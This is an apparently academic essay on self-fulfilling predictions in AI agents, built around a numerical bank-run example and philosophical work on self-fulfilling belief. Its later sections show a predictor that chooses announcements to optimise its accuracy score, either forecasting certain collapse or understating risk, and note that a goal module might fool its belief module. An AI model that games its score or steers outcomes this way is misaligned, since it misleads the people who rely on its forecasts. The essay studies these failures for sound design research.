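# Self-fulfilling prophecies in decision-making agents: why belief and goal modules cannot always be separated

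## Predictions that change what they predict

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because someone acts on it. Economists and sociologists have debated such predictions since at least the 1920s, usually in the context of banks, elections and markets. They also matter for artificial agents, because many designs assume that an agent can work out what is likely to happen and then separately choose what to do about it. That assumption fails when a prediction affects what it predicts and several different predictions would each come true if made, because choosing among them partly determines the outcome.

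### Beliefs in one module, goals in another

In the textbook picture an agent has two parts. The belief module, or predictor, outputs probabilities, and engineers judge it by their accuracy. The goal module ranks outcomes, usually with a utility function U that gives each outcome a number. To choose, the agent takes each available action a, multiplies the probability of every outcome o under that action by the utility of o, adds up the products, and performs the action with the highest total:

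EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

P and U are separate factors, so an engineer can replace one without changing the other. A better weather model is equally useful to an agent that hates getting wet and an agent that enjoys rain.

AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, is the purest example of an agent whose beliefs and goal are cleanly separated. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, uses AIXI as its model of this kind of agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. The weights represent its beliefs, and the sum of rewards represents its goal.

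Designers like to keep beliefs and goals in separate modules partly because the two are evaluated differently. Anyone can check a forecast against what happened without judging what would have been good, but no event can show that a utility function is mistaken. Separation also guards against wishful thinking, since a module without access to the utilities cannot bias its probabilities towards preferred outcomes. A predictor without goals also looks safe to build. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such a design in Scientist AI, a research programme built around a powerful predictor that is deliberately not an agent. If a separate agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a deployment layer compares the estimates with preset safety thresholds before allowing the installation. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects its predictions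 have after deployment.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a two-part agent can break down if its goal-pursuing part becomes much more capable than its belief-forming part and finds ways to fool it. Self-fulfilling predictions can cause trouble even when the parts don't conflict and both do exactly what their designers intended.

The accuracy of a forecast is usually measured with a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports the probability it actually believes. Demski and Garrabrant give an example with a card that is either high or low. Bob states a probability p that the card is high, and loses (1 − p)² dollars if it is and p² dollars if it is not. If his real credence, or degree of belief, is q, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Bob controls only the first term, which is zero when he reports q.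 With a credence of 0.5, he expects to lose 25 cents by saying 0.5 and 34 cents by saying 0.8. This assumes that q doesn't change with p, which is reasonable for a card lying face down. If the event responds to the report, both terms change with p, and the rule no longer guarantees that honest reporting minimizes his expected loss.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Merton (1948) coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, which introduced it with a parable. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing and holds much of its money in liquid form. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors come to withdraw their money, the queues frighten others into doing the same, and after two days the bank fails. The rumour was false when it started, and the bank would have gone on for years if nobody had believed it.

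Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the outset and makes itself true through the behaviour it provokes. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, improves the definition by replacing "false" with "false or arbitrary". In Biggs's example, police attack a crowd they believe to be violent, and the crowd fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was violent beforehand, but if the police had expected a peaceful crowd and held back, it would have dispersed. The original belief was arbitrary in the sense that a different belief would have created a different reality, even if nobody can call it false. Probabilistic forecasts also need the wider wording, because when the chance of a bank run depends on the forecast, there may be no prior chance for the forecast to get wrong.

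Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening, as Merton's depositors do when they take the bank's failure as proof that the rumour was true all along. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where everyone knows that drivers keep left because others do. For agent design, it is better to drop this second requirement, because a predictor may understand its own influence perfectly and still have several predictions to choose from, each of which would come true if made.

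Merton thought the pattern was unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) reports his counterexample, an automatic fire-control system that obeys only natural laws yet reacts to predictions. The counterexample seems right, because the pattern requires only something that responds to the forecast and affects the event, and a trading program can do that as well as a depositor can.

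### Reaction functions and fixed points

Let p be the probability that a predictor announces for some event, and let g(p) be the probability that the event then has. The map g is the reaction function. If the announcement has no influence, g is constant and its one value is the right answer. Otherwise the predictor faces a moving target, and a prediction is still correct after its release only if

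g(p) = p.

A number p that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of g, or a self-fulfilling prediction. "Correct" here means that, over many similar cases in which the predictor announces p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases.

The same equation appears in several fields. Machine-learning researchers study it as performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the distribution of the thing predicted, and call its solutions performatively stable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a prediction is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, provided the scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that the true probability is the only report with the best expected score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses the equation as a rule for releasing forecasts. The predictor must still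 endorse a forecast after accounting for the effects of its release, so a price forecast, for instance, must match how the market will move after the release.

### Why a correct prediction usually exists

The equation may not have a solution. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting is impossible in general, because people who hear a forecast may act to defeat it. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon the same year in a paper on election polls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which are not disclosed and so influence nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true despite its influence. It can if the quantities involved are bounded and the reaction function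 is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement produces only a small change in the result.

For a single probability, let d(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which the result exceeds the announcement. When the predictor announces 0, the result cannot be lower, so d(0) is zero or positive. When it announces 1, the result cannot be higher, so d(1) is zero or negative. Because d is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there g(p) = p. Simon presented this as a drawing exercise in which a line drawn from any point on the left edge of a unit square to any point on the right edge, without lifting the pencil, has to meet the diagonal from bottom left to top right. For forecasts of many numbers at once, such as the prices of all goods in a market, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's theorem, which says that every continuous map of a closed, bounded, convex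 region into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

The argument covers predictions that people would like to defeat. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, describes drivers who choose between two equally good roads and avoid whichever one they expect to be crowded. If they are told that 90 per cent will take road A, most of them take road B, but if they are told to expect an even split, they have no reason to make the prediction false.

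If the outcome reacts discontinuously to a prediction, there may be no correct prediction to announce. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a cartographer who must map the final route of an unfinished road, while the builders read the map and build so as to disprove it. In probabilities, this is a reaction function that equals 1 for announcements below 0.5 and 0 for all others. Its graph jumps over the diagonal, where the announced and actual probabilities are equal, so no single announcement is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

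Knowing that a correct forecast exists is also not enough to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes much of this difficulty with an efficient method for learning correct predictions from observed reactions. The method does not need g to be continuous, because the forecaster can randomise and forecasts only have to match outcomes on average. With the road builders' function, for example, a forecaster who tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.5 sees the event happen half the time, close to the average forecast of 0.495.

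So finding one correct prediction is manageable in many settings. The 1954 argument doesn't establish how many there are, since a pencil line from the left edge to the right can cross the diagonal more than once. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards the possibility of several correct predictions as the real problem with public prediction. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. An answer of 0.1 comes true because it drives away money and effort, and 0.9 comes true because it attracts them. An answer of 0.8 also comes true, but only precariously.

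The direction of the reaction determines whether there can be several answers. If g falls as p rises, as it does with the drivers, the line can cross the diagonal only once. For the line to cross twice, g must rise by exactly as much as p between the crossings. That happens when people do what they expect others to do. In the extreme case, g(p) = p for every p, and any announcement comes true. Palacio-Vera derives a continuum of answers for a population made up entirely of imitators who fully believe the forecaster, using bank depositors as his example.

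### A bank and a trusted predictor

A numerical version of Merton's bank makes the problem concrete. A predictor that depositors trust announces a probability p that there will be a run on their bank. The run then has probability

g(p) = p − (p − 0.2)(p − 0.6)(p − 1).

The formula is hypothetical. It stays between 0 and 1 and rises with p. g(p) equals p exactly when one of the three brackets is zero, so the fixed points are easy to read off as 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If there is a run, the bank fails and the deposits are worth 0; otherwise they are worth 100. Their expected value is therefore 100 × (1 − g(p)).

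| Announced probability p | Resulting probability of a run g(p) | Expected value of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 0.376 | 62.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.824 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the announcements in the table would be inaccurate. An announcement of 0 would do the depositors the most good, but it would be false, because a run would still have a 12 per cent chance. The three accurate announcements are worth 80, 40 and 0, and accuracy alone does not determine which one is made. Whatever does determine it is the selection rule, whether or not anyone intended it.

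Near a fixed point, the slope of g is the factor by which the reaction multiplies a small error in the forecast. The fixed points at 0.2 and 1 are stable because the slope there is 0.68, so the error shrinks. If the predictor announces 0.21, for example, the probability of a run is about 0.207, which is closer to 0.2. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable because the slope there is 1.16, so the error grows. An announcement of 0.61 leads to a probability of about 0.612. If the predictor revises its forecast every morning to match the probability that the previous one produced, a forecast that starts at 0.59 drifts down towards 0.2, and one that starts at 0.61 climbs towards 1. A difference of two percentage points on the first day therefore determines whether the bank probably survives or almost certainly fails.

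The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable, but a predictor that announces exactly 0.6 is as correct as one that announces 0.2. In performative prediction, all three fixed points are "performatively stable", because that term means only that the forecast is optimal for the distribution it brings about. Here, "stable" refers to how nearby predictions behave.

The alternation of stable, unstable and stable fixed points follows from a general result in topology, which McLennan (2016) uses in *The Index +1 Principle*. In the ordinary case, each fixed point has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. On the unit square, the index is +1 where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below and −1 where it crosses from below to above. Stable fixed points have index +1, so a reaction function with two of them must also have a fixed point with index −1. This explains the tipping point at 0.6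 and the unstable fixed point at 0.8 in Heitzig's startup.

### Forecasting one's own action

The predicted event can also be the forecaster's own action. Suppose a woman reading in a chair forms an expectation about whether she will stand up in the next minute. If she expects to stand, she closes her book and stands, and if she expects to stay seated, she keeps reading. Let p be her credence that she will stand and g(p) the probability that she does, given that credence. Then g(1) = 1 and g(0) = 0, so either expectation proves right.

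A self-fulfilling prophecy requires an agent whose expectation affects its behaviour. If an agent chose between standing and sitting by comparing their utilities, regardless of what it expected to do, its reaction function would be constant and only one forecast would be correct. But it is hard to keep the expectation out of the decision. AIXI is outside its environment and never has to predict itself. For an agent inside the world, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, its own next action is part of the environment, and a belief module that models the environment well will assign that action a probability.

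They show how badly this can go with a simple program that can take either five dollars or ten and is designed to get as much money as possible. Before acting, it searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that five yields more than ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it proves the sentence "taking five yields five, and taking ten yields zero". It then takes the five, which makes the sentence true, because five did yield five and, in logic, a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, implies that the program will find such a proof if it searches long enough. So it takes the five every time because it believes the ten would yield nothing, and it never tests that belief because it never takes the ten. In a variant, the program accepts any proof about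 what the two actions yield and takes the action that comes out better. The search order then determines whether it gets five dollars or ten, and so acts as a selection rule, though nobody designed it as one.

Demski and Garrabrant say that a powerful predictor can control an agent by choosing which of the consistent possibilities to tell it. When the predictor is the agent's own belief module, the agent is in a weaker position than the depositors. They could stop listening, but the agent's goal module has no other source of probabilities.

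## Can evidence choose between self-fulfilling beliefs?

A predictor that knows the depositors well can work out that 0.2, 0.6 and 1 are the only accurate announcements about the bank, but it still has to choose one. A short argument suggests that more evidence would not help it choose, although more evidence usually helps a forecaster who is hesitating between three probabilities of rain tomorrow. Philosophers have debated the argument's premises at length, because people's beliefs about their own exams, illnesses and athletic feats can be self-fulfilling too.

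### The argument in steps

1. Each fixed point is correct if the predictor adopts it.
2. Evidence about the world determines the reaction function g, and therefore the list of fixed points. It does not determine which fixed point to adopt.
3. The predictor has to output something.
4. So something other than evidence about the world selects the output.

Step 1 only restates the definition of a fixed point. Step 3 is hard to avoid because refusing to answer is also a response. Depositors may react to silence, and a goal module that receives no probability cannot calculate an expected utility.

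The argument depends mostly on step 2. If a forecaster wavers between 0.2 and 0.6 for the chance of rain, at least one of the numbers is already wrong, and the forecaster can use records of similar days to find out which. By contrast, better records of the depositors' behaviour would only improve the predictor's estimate of g. The predictor might learn that the middle crossing is at 0.61 rather than 0.6, but there would still be three crossings, and which of them comes true would depend on what it announces.

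The words "about the world" matter in steps 2 and 4 because a predictor may also have evidence about itself. If it has announced the lowest fixed point a hundred times, it can reasonably expect to do so again. Several of the philosophers' replies rely on this kind of evidence.

### Why the goal comes too late

In the textbook agent, the belief module runs first. Suppose it announces a probability of 1 that the bank will fail. A depositor who believes the announcement expects to get nothing if she leaves her money in the bank and whatever the bank can still pay if she withdraws it, so she rightly withdraws. Everyone else does the same, and the bank fails. The prediction was accurate and every depositor made the best decision given that prediction, but an announcement of 0.2 would have been equally accurate and would have left the deposits with an expected value of 80.

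Reversing the utility function shows how little the goal contributes. Suppose the predictor is the belief module of a system whose goal is for the deposits to keep their value, so its utility is 100 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. An engineer then swaps the two numbers.

| Announced probability of a run | Expected utility, original goal | Expected utility, opposite goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
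| 0.6 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

The two goals rank the three announcements in opposite orders. But the belief module has no access to the utilities, so it announces the same number before and after the swap. If that number is 1, a system built to protect the depositors produces the outcome that best serves the goal of ruining them. This insensitivity is useful in a weather forecast because it rules out wishful thinking. In the bank's case, the choice of announcement strongly affects whether the goal is met, but the goal has no influence on that choice.

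The test assumes that g stays the same when the goal changes, which isn't always true. A depositor might have so much money in the bank that her withdrawal alone would cause a run. If she wants to keep her money and is certain of a run, she withdraws it and causes the run. If she wanted to lose her money, the same certainty would lead her to leave it in the bank, so there would be no run and 1 would no longer be a fixed point. An agent's goal can therefore affect which predictions are self-fulfilling when its own actions help cause the event. But if several fixed points remain, the belief module still picks one before the goal module receives any input.

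### A belief or a preference?

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, and Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, disagreed about how to describe this selection. In the comments on an essay by Demski about the feedback AI systems receive in training, Byrnes suggested calling a system "purely epistemic" if its updates come only from things being true or false, never from things being good or bad.

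Byrnes argued that such updates do not determine which fixed point an agent reaches. Like the woman reading in her chair, he can expect to stand up or expect to stay seated, and either expectation will prove right. The epistemic loss, meaning the prediction error that training reduces, therefore favors neither one.

The bank illustrates the point. Suppose training measures squared error and treats each outcome as given, ignoring the announcement's influence on it. The average correction to an announcement p is then proportional to p − g(p), which is zero at 0.2, at 0.6 and at 1. (A process that searched for the announcement with the best expected score would not be indifferent between them.)

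This mattered to Byrnes because he thinks it is risky to edit a system in ways that increase its loss. If engineers gave an AI system false beliefs about biological weapons, for example, the learning process would keep pushing the system to correct them. It would not push against a mechanism that favours 0.2 over 1, because the predictor is equally accurate either way. Byrnes therefore classed the mechanism as a matter of preference. In his terms, it amounts to choosing a utility function within fixed-point decision theory, in which an agent picks the self-fulfilling belief whose consequences it values most. He thinks the human brain does something similar, with one system that forms expectations and another that evaluates them as good or bad.

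Demski replied that training a system on truth and falsehood does not guarantee that it lacks agency, because it can learn to use its predictions as actions. He offered a stricter definition, under which a purely epistemic system optimises only the accuracy of its beliefs and never changes the world to match them. Such a system would have to ignore the effects of its own predictions. Demski thought this would remove some dangers but did not endorse the design, since a widely trusted system could inadvertently produce harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. In his view, even "purely epistemic" systems make some important instrumental decisions, and designers should have them take some responsibility for making those decisions well. He also wanted the systems to tell users when any of several predictions would come true if made, and to leave the important choices to people.

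Despite the tone of their exchange, the two agreed that accuracy doesn't determine which self-fulfilling belief to choose, and both wanted a mechanism for choosing deliberately. Byrnes also pointed out that a good way of selecting fixed points should work whether a person or a component of the AI system reads the belief module's output and acts on it.

The remaining disagreement is largely about how to classify the choice between self-fulfilling beliefs. Byrnes's classification suits an engineer who wants to leave the belief module alone and add a separate component for preferences. Demski's is useful as a warning that a belief module left alone still influences what happens. The four-step argument is compatible with both, because it establishes that evidence about the world does not determine the choice, but doesn't address how to classify whatever does.

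### Rules for choosing a fixed point

Reaber's *Rational Feedback*, a philosophical study of beliefs that affect their own truth, calls this the "fixed point selection problem". In Reaber's model, a mind reader measures your credence in a proposition and then sets the chance that the proposition is true to f(your credence). You know the function f, which plays the same role as g.

Reaber first shows that a rational credence must be a fixed point. The argument uses David Lewis's Principal Principle, which is roughly that if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should equal that chance. If your credence is c, and you know both this and the function f, then you know that the chance is f(c), so the principle requires c = f(c). When f has several fixed points, this requirement does not determine which one to adopt.

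The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalisation. When you learn some evidence E, your new credence in any proposition should equal your earlier credence in it given that E is true. For self-fulfilling beliefs, this means adopting whichever fixed point conditionalising leads to, an answer that Reaber calls strangely uninformative. The rule may also be circular here. Your earlier credence in the event given E depends on how you expect to react to E. For the rule to work, the evidence has to include a description of your reaction, which the rule was supposed to determine.

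A more informative rule might pick the fixed point closest to 1/2, or the one farthest from it. At the bank, the first rule gives 0.6 and the second gives 1. Neither can give 0.2, because both choose by distance from 1/2 and ignore the facts about the bank. Reaber objects that such rules fail when two fixed points are equally distant from 1/2, and that they conflict with learning from experience. Someone who has always ended up at the fixed point closest to 1/2 has good reason to expect the same next time, whatever the official rule is.

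But experience cannot be decisive either. By the same reasoning, someone who has long been irrationally settling on credences that are not fixed points could become entitled to do so again, which seems wrong. Reaber is inclined to conclude that rationality has no informative answer to the selection problem, but concedes that these arguments are weak.

### Greaves's leap

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined the idea that adopting a credence is like any other act, and is rational if the credence can be expected to be accurate. In her Leap case, someone is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps. His chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. The reaction function is therefore g(p) = p, and every credence from 0 to 1 is correct if he holds it.

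Greaves considered both of the usual ways of calculating an act's expected results. The causal version counts only what the act would cause, while the evidential version counts everything it would indicate. The two agree here because the jumper's confidence both causes and indicates his success. Carr reports in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that both versions permit only credences of 0 and 1, and that Greaves accepts this result.

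The expected squared error from reporting p when the probability is q is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). In Leap, q always equals p, so the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and zero for credences of 0 and 1. The jumper can therefore guarantee perfect accuracy by being certain that he will cross or by being certain that he will fall. The rule excludes all credences between 0 and 1 but scores the two certainties equally, so it leaves open the choice that matters to him.

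Even when the pursuit of accuracy gives a single answer, that answer may contradict the evidence. Marxen's *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* presents a version of another of Greaves's cases, set in a garden. Emily sees a child in front of her, and five more children in a nearby house can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is 0, all five will come out to play. Otherwise, each tosses a fair coin to decide. If she is certain that the child she sees is there, she has one perfect credence and five credences of 0.5, so her average squared error is 1.25/6, or about 0.21. If she is certain that the child is not there, she has one completely wrong credence and five perfect ones, so her average is 1/6, or about 0.17. She is more accurate overall if she denies that the child is there. A rule that counts the effects of beliefs on their accuracy may therefore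 select a belief, but not by following the evidence.

Carr thinks that this kind of rule misunderstands belief, which should fit the world rather than change the world to fit it. In her example, which has the same structure as Leap, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will. Carr gives three reasons why the evidence permits a credence of 0.5, contrary to both rules Greaves considered. First, you might have good evidence from experience that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. Second, the teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, so a symmetrical credence seems reasonable. Third, it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

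These arguments make a good case that 0.5 is permissible, but they don't show that evidence selects it. On Carr's account, you conditionalise on what the teacher tells you, so your new credence in success equals your earlier credence in success given that information. If that was 0.5, you end up at 0.5. If it was 0.9, you end up at 0.9 and are just as correct. Similarly, two predictors could have identical data about the depositors but different starting probabilities, so that one announces 0.2 and the other announces 1. Conditionalisation breaks the tie, but the starting probabilities determine which belief is selected.

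Marxen tries to avoid this gap with a case in which the evidence clearly supports one number. Sony has to take a mathematics course that will go well if he does some unpleasant preparation and badly if he doesn't. He will prepare unless he becomes highly confident that the course will go badly. Based on his history, he has an even chance of becoming that pessimistic, so a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly seems rational. But certainty that he will do badly would have a lower expected squared error, close to zero rather than 0.25, because it would stop him from preparing.

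Marxen's objection to the accuracy rule is convincing, but Sony cannot keep a credence of 0.5. If he still gives failure a probability of 0.5 when it is time to prepare, he is not highly confident of failing, so he prepares and does well. His 0.5 describes his uncertainty about which state of mind he will end up in. A classmate could consistently keep a credence of 0.5 that Sony will fail, because her credence does not affect him. Sony's evidence can be used to predict whether he will become optimistic or pessimistic, but some other process determines which he becomes.

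The philosophers Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein have tried to keep accuracy as the aim of belief while ignoring how beliefs affect it. As Marxen reports their view, a credence is valuable for being accurate, and gets no credit for causing the world to match it. Marxen compares this to a trader choosing between two cars. A sensible trader considers whether buying a car would change its price, even though the car's value does not consist in how it came to have that value. If accuracy is a goal, it is hard to see why someone pursuing it should disregard a known way of getting more of it. And when the calculation leaves out the effects of adopting a credence, it relies on the credences the agent already has, so which credence is selected again depends on where the agent started.

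### Epistemic freedom

The philosopher David Velleman goes further, concluding that if every available belief would be correct, a thinker is free to choose among them and may do so for practical reasons. He calls this epistemic freedom. In the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton explains that the idea comes from Velleman's theory of intention, which holds that an intention to do something is a self-fulfilling belief that one will do it as a result of having that belief. A person deciding whether to go out can therefore correctly affirm either "I will go out" or "I will stay in".

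Velleman's critics insist that a rational belief has to be based on evidence. He replies that this is a prejudice acquired from ordinary cases, in which believing something doesn't affect whether it is true. Reaber, who thinks Velleman's position is closer to the truth than most philosophers allow, adds that it is hard to say what the critics' requirement would achieve, since a self-fulfilling belief adopted without evidence is still true, accurate and reliable.

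Reaber's example of the king's advisor suggests how close believing can come to deciding. A king captures you and sends you a prisoner's case history each morning. He then measures your credence that the prisoner will be executed and carries out the execution with probability equal to that credence. At first you might try to predict what will happen, but after many days you might simply think of yourself as deciding each prisoner's fate. Reaber leaves open whether you would then be choosing what to believe. Either way, a predictor in the advisor's position controls each prisoner's chance of execution, even if its designers describe its task as forecasting.

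*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* questions whether a lack of constraints on belief best explains why people seem free when they deliberate. It favours a simpler account, in which agents seem free partly because their evidence leaves open how they will decide. This account doesn't permit anyone to believe at will, but it fits the second step of the argument well, because both start from evidence that doesn't settle the agent's own choice.

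Gregory Antill objects directly to Velleman in *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018). In his main example, a billionaire offers you a million dollars on the sole condition that you believe you will become a millionaire. Barring some other windfall, you will be right whether you believe this or disbelieve it. Antill distinguishes the aim of acquiring a true belief from the aim of believing what is true. You have shown that you will acquire a true belief either way, but you haven't shown whether you will be a millionaire. If belief aims at determining whether the proposition is true, neither the money nor the guarantee of being right gives you a reason to believe it.

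This objection removes a reason for a predictor to choose one forecast but doesn't supply another. A predictor that could show that each of the three announcements would be accurate would have established that it will be right, but not whether there will be a run. Antill's distinction therefore supports the second step of the argument, that reasons showing each of several predictions would be correct do not show which of them will be.

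Antill's own solution, from the earlier doctoral dissertation *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (2016), is that people who face a choice of self-fulfilling beliefs should adopt the one that would be best if it were true. A hungry child should believe she will be fed if that belief prompts a parent to feed her, and a teacher whose expectations affect her students' results should expect them to do well.

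Optimistic reasons differ from the pragmatic reasons for belief that the dissertation rejects, although relying on them sounds like the practical choice that Antill denies to Velleman. A pragmatic reason shows something good about having a belief, as the billionaire's payment would if it rewarded the belief itself, whereas an optimistic reason shows something good about the situation the belief describes. Antill argues that optimistic reasons can be reasons for thinking a proposition true, because someone whose belief controls the outcome can determine what is true by deciding what to make true.

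Philosophers can reasonably ask whether such reasons are epistemic, but the bank example shows that the label makes little difference to the design of an agent. Under the original utility function, 0.2 is the best of the three accurate predictions, so Antill's principle selects it. Under the opposite utility function, the principle selects 1, even though the evidence about the depositors is the same. A module that followed the principle would need the utility function as an input, so it could not be a belief module in the textbook sense.

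### Following the evidence already there

Other philosophers deny that a belief becomes rational because it would be true if you held it. Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, imagines that your toothbrush is good for another month, so you will almost certainly use it again. If you came to believe strongly that you would never use it again, you would throw it away, and the belief would be true. Marxen says this belief is still clearly not rational. On the other side, the philosopher James Joyce has written that wishful thinking can be legitimate when a belief contributes to its own truth.

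Marxen supports the verdict by arguing that if it is rational to believe something, it should be rational to act as if it is probably true. So if it were rational to believe that you will never use the toothbrush again, it would be rational to buy another today, which it plainly isn't. Marxen concludes that rationality guides us to true propositions, not to true beliefs. This resembles Antill's distinction, but Marxen uses it to defend an ordinary reliance on evidence, on which you should believe that you will use the toothbrush again because you probably will.

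The evidence in this case does favour one self-fulfilling belief over another, because you know that people rarely form strange convictions about their toothbrushes. That is evidence about how your own beliefs are likely to develop, and so about which fixed point you will reach. A predictor with a settled habit can use the same kind of evidence. If it has always announced 0.2, it can expect to announce 0.2 again, and the bank will then face that probability. But the first announcement had no earlier record behind it, and if the habit had been to announce 1, the evidence would have favoured 1 just as strongly.

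The most promising attempt to use evidence to choose between self-fulfilling beliefs starts from the evidence an agent has before it forms either one. Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, examine several versions of evidentialism, the view that evidence alone determines what it is rational to believe. On the first versions they consider, the agent should believe a self-fulfilling proposition if this prior evidence supports it, and disbelieve it if the evidence supports the opposite.

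If the evidence is neutral, the agent should at first suspend judgment. But the proposition is true only if the agent believes it, so suspending judgment makes it false. Once the agent notices this, it should disbelieve the proposition, and it can keep disbelieving it without contradiction. Someone with no other prospect of wealth, going only by the evidence, would therefore turn down the billionaire's million.

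This procedure selects a single belief based on a fact about the world, namely what happens in the absence of belief. A predictor could do something similar with probabilities by starting from the baseline, the probability of a run if it announces nothing, and revising its intended announcement to match the predicted reaction until the number stops changing. As with the daily forecasts, it would end at 0.2 if it started below 0.6 and at 1 if it started above. Tal and Silva describe a comparable process, in which an agent with a middling credence has to keep raising it in tiny steps because the chance is always slightly higher.

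The procedure requires an agent to adopt an attitude that it knows it will have to abandon at once, which they regard as a serious drawback. They therefore consider a simpler principle, on which it is rational to believe whatever your evidence puts you in a position to know. Someone who understands that a belief is self-fulfilling is in a position to know it by believing it, and the same is true of the opposite belief. The simpler principle avoids the awkward revisions by permitting both beliefs, so it no longer selects between them.

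Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, also ends with more than one permissible belief. Roth argues that you should believe what it would be best to believe, in the sense of "best" that applies to belief. Part of the argument is that if you may adopt a belief, it should still be permissible once you have adopted it. Roth adds that causing other good beliefs does not make a belief better, so Emily does not have to deny that there is a child in front of her. But in William James's original story of the leap, a stranded climber succeeds if he believes he can make the jump and fails if he believes he can't, and Roth finds both beliefs equally permissible.

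Evidence can select a fixed point if the agent has a rule that connects evidence to fixed points. Conditionalisation does this through the agent's starting probabilities, Marxen's principle through the agent's expectations about its own habits, and the first of Tal and Silva's procedures through a baseline, which is what happens without any belief. The last rule depends least on the agent, since an outsider could measure the baseline. But the evidence does not establish that revision should start from the baseline. A predictor that began its revisions at 0.9 would have the same data about the depositors, end at 1, and be equally accurate.

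## What scoring and training select by default

If neither the evidence nor the designers determine which accurate announcement the predictor makes about the bank, in practice the reward for accuracy and the training procedure do. The result depends on whether the predictor accounts for its own influence. If it does, and it looks for the announcement with the best expected score, it announces that the bank will certainly fail. If it instead treats each outcome as if it would have happened anyway, it ends up announcing a failure probability of 0.2 or 1, depending on where its training started.

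### A predictor that maximises its score

Suppose the predictor loses the squared error of its announcement, like Bob in the card game. With the run's probability g(p) in place of Bob's credence q, the expected loss is

L(p) = (p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The first term measures inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Bob could change only the first, but a predictor that depositors trust can change both.

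At a fixed point the first term is zero and the loss is p(1 − p), so the bank's three accurate announcements have losses of 0.16, 0.24 and 0. The predictor announces 1, the depositors withdraw their money, the bank fails, and the predictor gets a perfect score. The loss neither rewards nor penalizes the bank's failure itself, and the predictor selects certain collapse only because it is the easiest of the three futures to forecast. If the fixed points had been 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the same predictor would have announced 0 and the bank would have survived.

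This predictor is accurate, but a small change to the problem can make it inaccurate. Suppose the designers, worried about panics, forbid announcements above 0.8. Announcing 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.146, and the accurate 0.2 gives 0.16. The allowed announcement with the lowest loss is close to 0.035. It makes the probability of a run about 0.125 and gives a loss of about 0.117. Understating the risk by nine percentage points adds only 0.008 to the loss, while the calmer depositors reduce the unpredictability term from 0.16 to 0.109. The depositors happen to benefit, since their deposits are now worth 87.5 instead of 80, but an insurer who relied on the 3.5 per cent figure would charge far too little.

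The slope of L shows why moving away from an honest announcement can often lower L. At a fixed point, this slope equals g′(p)(1 − 2p), where g′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. At 0.2 it is about 0.41, so a slightly lower announcement reduces L. At 0.6 it is about −0.23, so a slightly higher one does. At 1 it is −0.68, but no higher announcement is possible. A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore minimize L only if p = 0.5 or g′(p) = 0, meaning that small changes in the announcement have essentially no effect on the event's probability.

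### How inaccurate the best-scoring report can be

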